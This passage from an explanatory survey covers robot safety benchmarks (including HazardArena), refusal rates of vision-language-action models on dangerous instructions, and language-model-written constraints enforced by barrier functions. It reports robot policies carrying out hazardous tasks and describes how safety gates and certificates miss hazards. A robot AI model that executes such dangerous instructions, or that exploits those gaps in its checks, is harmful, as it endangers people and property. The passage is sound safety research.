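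The benchmark has the same limit. The safety constraints in its physical suites are checks on contact and force, such as whether the robot touches a perfume bottle. The semantic suite involves no motion. A model receives one still image and an instruction, and must decide whether the request is safe. The table gives the share of dangerous instructions that each of the two tested models refused.

| Type of dangerous instruction | RoboBrain2.0-7B (%) | RynnBrain-CoP (%) |
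|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80 | 56 |
| Harmful by physical common sense | 40 | 72 |
| Harmful only in context | 20 | 36 |

Each level has only five tasks, which each model attempted ten times, so the percentages are rough. Still, both models accepted most of the instructions that were dangerous only in context, a group that includes the wrong-medicine example.

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests semantic hazards in motion, using pairs of scenes that need the same movement and differ only in what an object is. In one scene, the robot puts a power bank on a tray, and in the other, on a stovetop. Because the layouts and motions match, a filter that uses only positions would give nearly the same answer in both scenes. The 51 risky tasks cover seven kinds of hazard, including contaminated food, fire and privacy.

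Chen and colleagues trained four VLA policies on the safe scenes alone. As the policies got better at the safe tasks, they also carried out more of the dangerous ones, because nothing in the training had taught them when not to use their skills. The pattern held on a physical Franka arm. The benchmark also records whether a policy came close to completing the hazard, so a robot that drops the power bank just above the stove does not count as having refused.

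### Can language models supply the missing constraints?

One could reply that language models have plenty of common sense about bleach, knives and stoves, and are improving quickly, so a model could write the constraints and barriers could enforce them.

Several systems already translate natural-language rules into formal constraints. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a system for mobile robots in which a language module maps a person's free-form rules to predefined constraint templates and a perception module locates the objects the rules mention. *STeP* (2026) cites several tools that translate English requirements into signal temporal logic. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether their language-conditioned shield was just avoiding everything by running it twice in each scene with the same constraint, once with the robot heading for the forbidden object and once for a harmless one.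 The shield treated the two cases differently.

Listing semantic hazards explicitly works well when a hazard can be expressed as a geometric constraint once someone has named it. Brunke and colleagues got 99% recall on such constraints from a 2024 model, and newer models would probably improve both recall and precision. A person can also read the list before the robot moves and delete an entry such as "laptop: above" or add a new one.

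The safety certificate covers only the constraint as stated. For example, a language model might return "do not hold water above the laptop," and the robot might set the cup down 3 cm to the side, where its forearm later tips it over. Water runs under the keyboard even though the barrier function h stays positive throughout. The theorem guarantees only that the cup stays out of a region, and the constraint leaves out most of the ways water can reach a laptop. A better language model is less likely to write a bad constraint, but it doesn't change what the theorem proves.

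Every step before the QP can introduce an error of this sort. The detector can mislabel a baking tray as a laptop, as in the earlier cases of filters that guarded the wrong thing, and the language model then reasons correctly from the wrong label. A hazard may also not fit the available vocabulary. Brunke and colleagues use 12 spatial relationships and leave "blocking", as in blocking a doorway, to future work. A constraint can also go out of date while the robot is moving, because the language model ran before the scene changed.

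A model can also judge the whole action instead of writing a constraint. Chen and colleagues used a vision-language model as a gate that checks the scene at the start of the task and about every 20 steps, and makes the robot hold still if it detects a danger. The gate missed hazards that the underlying model failed to recognize. They also trained a policy on examples of refusal, but it learned surface patterns that failed when safe and dangerous scenes looked or sounded alike. Neither approach comes with a certificate, but the gate at least addresses hazards in the goal, which a list of forbidden regions does not.

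An engineer who combines a language model with a barrier therefore needs to report two error rates. The first is how often the robot breaks the stated constraints, which the QP can bring close to zero. The second is how often the stated constraints leave out a real hazard, and measuring it requires a list of hazards from another source. Brunke and colleagues reported both, including a rate of 0% for the first.
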